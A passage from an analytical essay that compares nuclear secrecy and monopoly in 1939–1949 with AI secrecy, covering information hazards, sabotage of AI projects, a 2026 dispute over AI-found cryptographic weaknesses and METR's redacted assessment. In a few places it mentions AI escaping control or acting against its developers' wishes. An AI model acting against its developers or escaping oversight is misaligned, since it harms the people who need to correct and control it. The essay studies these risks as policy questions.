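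Other explanations of non-use don't rely on a taboo. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a review of the debate, contrasts the moral explanation with one based on fear of retaliation. Fear of retaliation can't easily explain why nuclear countries have also spared opponents without nuclear weapons. T. V. Paul prefers to speak of a tradition, according to The Strategist's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use*. He thinks governments hold back because the consequences would be horrendous and would ruin their reputation. Emmerson's memo fits Paul's account at least as well as Tannenwald's, because the memo was largely about what other countries would think.

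Which word is right hardly matters for the counterfactual, because both accounts give Hiroshima some role and imply that a first use in Korea would have been more likely without it. Nobody can say how much worse that would have been. In *Thomas Schelling's Nobel Prize Speech*, the economist and nuclear strategist said the history that would have followed a nuclear attack in Korea or China was speculative. Such an attack might have made atomic bombs an ordinary part of war, or it might have produced the same revulsion five years later.

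A history without Hiroshima would not necessarily have been safer, since the memory of the bombing could have saved many lives even if it made a later war only slightly less likely. If that memory lowered by 0.2 percentage points the chance of a war that would have killed 100 million people, it prevented 200,000 expected deaths, more than the bomb killed in Hiroshima by the end of 1945. This does not justify the bombing, which Truman did not order to prevent a later war.

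### Would a third conventional war have been likelier?

If there had been no bomb until the mid-1950s, there would have been no nuclear deterrent against a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Many people credit the bomb with preventing a third world war. Stalin's behaviour gives this view some support, since he took few risks while only the Americans had the bomb.

The political scientist John Mueller has argued that memories of the Second World War would have kept the peace even without nuclear weapons. That is plausible for 1946, when the Soviet Union was exhausted, but less convincing for 1955, after a decade of rebuilding. Without atomic bombs, the United States might also have kept a much larger army in Europe, and that army could have deterred Stalin.

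At most, the bomb made the United States and the Soviet Union less willing to fight each other directly. It did not prevent every conventional war, since China fought American troops in Korea without having nuclear weapons.

Suppose a great-power war would have had a 1 per cent chance of starting each year without the bomb and would have killed 30 million people, whereas with the bomb the chance was 0.5 per cent and the toll 60 million. Expected deaths over ten years would be about 3 million in either case. In the late 1940s, when the American arsenal was small, atomic bombs would probably have added far fewer than 30 million deaths to a war, so if they halved the risk of war, they reduced expected deaths. By the 1960s, a nuclear war could have killed so many people that halving the risk would no longer have made up for the added deaths.

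### A sum for two more years of monopoly

The history without leaks is the easiest to put into numbers, because it mainly replaces two years in which both countries had the bomb with two in which only one did. Let *h*₁ be the yearly chance of a catastrophic war when one country has the bomb, and *s*₁ the number of people it would kill. Let *h*₂ and *s*₂ be the same quantities when two countries have it. Two more years of monopoly change expected deaths by

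2(*h*₁*s*₁ − *h*₂*s*₂).

A negative result means that the longer monopoly saves lives. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Case | *h*₁ | *s*₁ | *h*₂ | *s*₂ | Change in expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1% | 10 million | 0.5% | 100 million | −0.8 million |
| Monopoly much more dangerous | 10% | 10 million | 0.5% | 100 million | +1 million |
| Break-even | 5% | 10 million | 0.5% | 100 million | 0 |
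| Small Soviet arsenal | 1% | 10 million | 0.5% | 15 million | +0.05 million |

With the starting values, war is twice as likely under the monopoly but kills a tenth as many people, so the longer monopoly is safer. If the other three numbers stay fixed, the longer monopoly is more dangerous, as Hall's defenders need it to be, only if the yearly chance of war under it (*h*₁) is above 5 per cent. A guess of 1 or 2 per cent for a preventive war under Truman is well below that, although *h*₁ also includes wars that began in other ways.

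The last row gives a reason to doubt the first. A toll of 100 million is more plausible for a war in the 1960s than for one in 1950, when the Soviet Union had only a few bombs. If *s*₂ is 15 million, the longer monopoly is already slightly worse at 1 per cent a year. But if the whole Soviet build-up had come two years later, there would have been two fewer years with large arsenals on both sides, and 100 million would be closer to the right number.

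The calculation holds the risk constant, although the temptation to attack would probably have grown as the monopoly neared its end. It leaves out any effect on later years, such as a faster arms race or a weaker taboo on nuclear use. It also excludes smaller wars, so avoiding the Korean War would not count in favour of the monopoly. Nor does it include what either government might have gained by threats alone, the danger Hall described to his Soviet contact in 1944.

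## What the case shows about concealing discoveries in AI and cryptography

Writers on dangerous research still use the physicists of 1939 as their standard example. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a co-author of the paper on the unilateralist's curse, supplied much of their vocabulary in 2011. He defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Detailed information, such as the blueprint of a bomb, is a data hazard. An idea hazard arises when a general idea is enough to set someone to work, even without details. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to knowledge already available and so shows that it matters.

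Klaus Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb was a data hazard, while the bombing of Hiroshima spread the bare idea that a bomb was possible. The sentence about reactor poisoning became an attention hazard when it was cut from the Smyth Report. Ord says the cut showed Soviet readers that the problem was important.

### What if bombs had been easy to make?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagined a history of "easy nukes", in which Leo Szilard finds that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Few other physicists would keep quiet unless Szilard told them why they should, but telling them would spread the secret. Bostrom argues that such a discovery might destroy civilisation unless governments could watch and police people far more closely than they do now.

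Szilard could write to Joliot about bombs because nobody could build one from a letter, yet his secrecy pact still failed within weeks. His problem would have been much harder if bombs had been easy to build. Secrecy would then have been the only protection, and it would probably have failed within months. The American monopoly lasted four years because the Soviet Union had to find uranium and build factories, so it is poor evidence that secrecy could contain a discovery that requires neither.

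Easy nukes would also have changed where the danger came from. Truman would have had to worry about every angry person with a battery, rather than one rival government that he could threaten or bargain with.

### How long an AI secret might last

Ord uses Soviet spying to argue that developers must work out how to control AI while they are building it, rather than just before it reaches general intelligence, as some people have suggested. Even if a developer had security as good as that of Los Alamos, he expects its key ideas to leak within roughly two months to two years. Rivals would then be close behind, and the leader would have almost no time to work on safety.

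The dates fit Ord's range. A summary of the British MAUD report reached Moscow about two months after the committee finished it. Soviet scientists learned of the plutonium route in March 1943, about two years after Glenn Seaborg's team isolated the element. But only the Soviet Union spied this well, with the help of committed communists abroad, and he accepts that this may have been unusual. He still guesses that spying will work for those who try it and suggests that a belief in open technology could motivate leakers as communism once did.

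His range covers ideas, and a country that had the idea of a bomb still needed years to build one. An AI developer that learns a rival's idea may already own the data centre it needs, so it could catch up almost as soon as the idea leaks. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, mentions estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If so, the leading developers have far less time than the four years the United States had, in which it failed to reach any agreement on international control of the bomb.

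### Sabotage before the monopoly begins

In the late 1940s the danger was that the country with the bomb would attack the one without it. Some writers on AI now fear instead that a country falling behind will attack before its rival gains a monopoly.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers a state that tries to be the only one with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Its rivals would have reason to fear both its success, which could leave them at its mercy, and its failure, if the AI escaped control. They could sabotage the AI's training with covert cyberattacks or, at the extreme, bomb data centres. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and says it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, the paper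 recommends that governments make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see something of what goes on inside them.

Hendrycks and colleagues mention as precedents Bertrand Russell's proposal to attack the Soviet Union and American discussions in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme. These show that people consider such attacks, but the United States carried out neither attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The Allied sabotage of heavy-water supplies from Norway is a better precedent because it happened, but the Allies were already at war with Germany, whose government was by then no longer trying to build a bomb.

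Sabotage is more tempting than the war Truman refused to start, because it might do the attacker very little harm. The main risk is that the victim retaliates and a war follows. If a war would do the attacker 500 units of harm and stopping the project would bring 10 units of benefit, sabotage makes sense only if the chance of war is below 2 per cent. But if the project would give its owner lasting control over everyone else, stopping it might bring 400 units of benefit, and the attacker would accept up to an 80 per cent chance of war.

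Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, see this problem in proposals for an American race to superintelligence. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument. To be decisive, the advantage would have to come suddenly, since rivals could keep up with slow gains, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. A nuclear-armed rival that believed this would see the project as a threat to its survival. It might risk a limited attack on data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman call such an attack pre-emptive, though "preventive" is the better word.

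Katzke and Futerman allow that a rival might leave a superintelligence project alone if it didn't understand what superintelligence would mean, if the project stayed secret, or if it believed it could win the race itself. The Manhattan Project benefited from the first two conditions. Germany knew almost nothing about it. Stalin did know, but he was fighting Germany alongside the Americans and had no way to bomb Tennessee. So the fact that nobody attacked the Manhattan Project is weak evidence that a rival would leave a superintelligence project alone. Katzke and Futerman think a project on the necessary scale would be almost impossible to hide.

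Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments are in a trust dilemma, in which each would rather that nobody raced and will race only if it expects others to. For example, a government might get 4 points if both sides hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if only the other side races. It should then hold back if it thinks the other side is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Joliot's refusal in 1939 came from a similar doubt about what others would do. If racing alone is worth 5 points instead of 3, there is no trust dilemma, because the government should race whatever it expects the other side to do. Katzke and Futerman think winning alone is worth less than it looks, because the winner might lose control of its AI or hand enormous power to the few people who controlled it. A government that dismissed those dangers would have reason to race even if it trusted the other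 side to hold back.

They are also hopeful that an agreement could be verified, because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI. That difference now seems doubtful. In 2026 two American companies found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet while testing general-purpose models before release. An inspector could not easily have classed those models as civilian or military.

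### The cryptography dispute of 2026

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. Someone who finds a shortcut may be able to read messages or forge signatures. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published two new attacks that its researchers had found with the help of one of its models. Neither attack affected any system in use. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), one seriously weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other worked against a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type.

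Later findings did affect systems in use, and the companies kept the details secret. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American code-breaking agency, about unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not broken the encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause this work.

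VandeHei could not tell whether all the companies had paused, but two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three had. They said Google's research had almost stopped in November, and one said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. On 2 December the NSA publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) issued a joint statement that did not mention a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

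The two companies made their discoveries separately, within months of each other. They do not say whether they found the same weaknesses, but the timing resembles that of early reactor theory, when physicists in four countries independently found the same formula. This suggests that other developers with similar models could find such weaknesses too.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, by the cryptographer Goldwasser (2026), supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research itself. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and she doubts that anyone can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed her view that slowing research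 will not stop adversaries, which is hard to reconcile with a voluntary pause.

A rough calculation shows what a pause might gain and lose. If five laboratories, three of them American, would each find a particular weakness at a rate of once a year, together they would find it in 2.4 months on average. If the American laboratories stop, the average wait rises to six months. The extra 3.6 months to replace weak systems would be useful, since Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027. But the pause would also remove a 60 per cent chance that an American laboratory finds the weakness first and can warn the government. One of the other two laboratories would find it instead, and might tell nobody.

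The best argument for the pause is that other countries might get hold of American findings. VandeHei says that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work, and that the companies are responsible for their own security. If thieves got half of the discoveries before anyone could act on them, the chance that the Americans found a weakness first and kept it secret would fall from 60 to 30 per cent. The case for a pause depends heavily on the fraction stolen, and nobody outside the companies and the government has a good estimate of it.

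Geo News reports that the NSA is considering stricter rules, under which it may require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work at AI companies and ask to see any important code-breaking results first. One source said that some foreign cryptographers could be barred from reading their own work, which recalls Keith Brueckner's trouble over laser fusion. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the government was right to make such decisions. The security expert Christopher Soghoian said "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and expected the effort to fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway.

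Soghoian is right about the long run, but a secret may need to last only until people have replaced the weak systems. This is the biggest difference from the bomb. In 1945 nobody could make a city safe from an atomic explosion, so extra years of secrecy were useful only if governments spent them reaching an agreement. A company can protect its future messages by changing its software, and it has good reason to do so quickly because the change won't protect messages that someone has already copied and stored.

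The NSA also has a reason to want the weak systems to stay in use, because it could read other countries' messages until those countries changed systems. Like the American lead in atomic bombs, an unrepaired weakness is a temporary advantage, and its holder may be tempted to use it before it disappears. In this case the agency warned the public sooner than the companies had expected, which counts in its favour, although outsiders cannot know what it did with the findings before December.

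The warning also had a drawback, because foreign researchers now know that there is something to find. Reports of the pause gave them the same hint that missing journal articles once gave Georgii Flerov. But people would not have replaced their systems without being told there was a problem. Anthropic and OpenAI at least withheld the dates of their discoveries, which would have shown how quickly a capable model can find such a weakness and so helped a rival decide whether to look.

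### Evidence that only the inspectors saw

In another case that autumn, Anthropic withheld the evidence for a finding about itself. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, examined how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the speed-up came from using AI to do the research.

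METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

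A British House of Commons committee then asked for the missing material. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide it, calling it highly commercially sensitive. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

This arrangement is close to what the nuclear negotiators of 1946 failed to achieve. METR, an outsider, saw confidential material from Anthropic and told everyone how fast the work was going without explaining how to copy it. That is much better than the forecast of a long monopoly that Truman had from Groves, because METR doesn't have the kind of stake in Anthropic's success that Groves had in his own project.

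But members of Parliament still have to trust METR's reading of evidence they cannot see, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. A second group of inspectors with the same access would help more than publishing everything. If both groups independently reached the same conclusion, outsiders would have more reason to believe it, and competitors would learn nothing more about the methods.

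Even the published conclusion may speed up other developers, because it gives them good reason to think that using AI to do AI research works. Other governments similarly learned from Hiroshima that a bomb was worth the cost. Anthropic could have kept its conclusion from other developers only by keeping it from the public too.

### Fission and AI compared

These cases suggest that some parts of the nuclear experience apply to AI much better than others.

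| | Fission, 1939–1949 | AI in 2026 | Does the nuclear lesson apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce material | Uranium, which turned up in more and more places | Advanced chips, which only a few factories can make | Yes, and controls may work better |
| Finished product | Plutonium, which nobody can copy | A model stored as files, which a thief can copy | No, because theft can replace years of work |
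| Who does the work | A few governments | Many companies, some of which give their models away | Szilard's pact is a better guide than wartime secrecy |
| Sign of success | An explosion | Gradual progress with no agreed finishing line | Only partly |
| Learning from the leader | Spies, and debris from tests | Spies, and the answers that a public model gives | Yes, but leaks are harder to stop |

Hendrycks and colleagues compare advanced chips to uranium, and want governments to track them and stop smuggling. Groves's attempt to corner the world's uranium failed because Soviet prospectors found more. A rival can't get advanced chips by prospecting, so controlling them could hold it back for longer than controlling ore did. Chip controls work best against a rival that wants to train a new model, because running a stolen one takes far fewer chips.

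A stolen AI model is worth much more than a stolen bomb design. Stalin had the drawings but still had to pay for plants to make the bomb material, whereas a thief who copies a trained model's files immediately has what the developer's spending produced. Those files therefore need better protection than Los Alamos gave its designs.

Competitors can also learn from an AI model without stealing anything. In a method called distillation, a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Soviet Union could not buy an American bomb to take apart, but anyone can pay to use a commercial model. A company can watch for suspicious customers or limit what they may ask, but it still has to show customers the answers it sells.

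A monopoly in AI is harder to recognise because AI development has no clear end point. According to an article from West Point's Modern War Institute, some senior American officials refused to believe their nuclear monopoly was over in 1949, even with radioactive dust from the Soviet test as evidence. Governments will probably have no such clear evidence that a rival has built the first superintelligence. This uncertainty could lead them to arm faster and spy more, but it could also make them less willing to strike first. The CIA's mistaken forecasts of the Soviet bomb give some support to the second possibility, because they may have eased the pressure to attack.

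The Modern War Institute also notes that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, have taken years or decades to spread through an economy. If AI changes the balance of power that slowly, the commitment problem is much weaker, because no single year's change would be large enough to justify a war. METR's finding is a reason to doubt that the change will be slow. If a leading developer now improves its models twice as fast as before, a 90-day lead gives it as much advantage as a 180-day lead used to. Even a short lead could therefore tempt a government to use it, or frighten its rivals.

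An agreement among so many companies to withhold results has the same weakness as Szilard's. Three companies may pause while a fourth publishes or sells the same ability. A government can order its own companies to stop, as Groves could order his laboratories, but it has no power over developers abroad. A pact without China would have a gap at least as large as the one Joliot worried about.

Secrecy about AI can also hide mistakes in controlling it, a danger the bomb did not pose in the same way. Nuclear security mostly means controlling people, whereas an AI system might itself act against its developers' wishes. The flaw in Edward Teller's early hydrogen bomb design meant only that the bomb would not work, but a similar flaw in a developer's safety methods could mean losing control of the AI. Developers therefore have a strong reason to share their safety research and what they know about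 their models' failures, even if they hide how they made the models capable.
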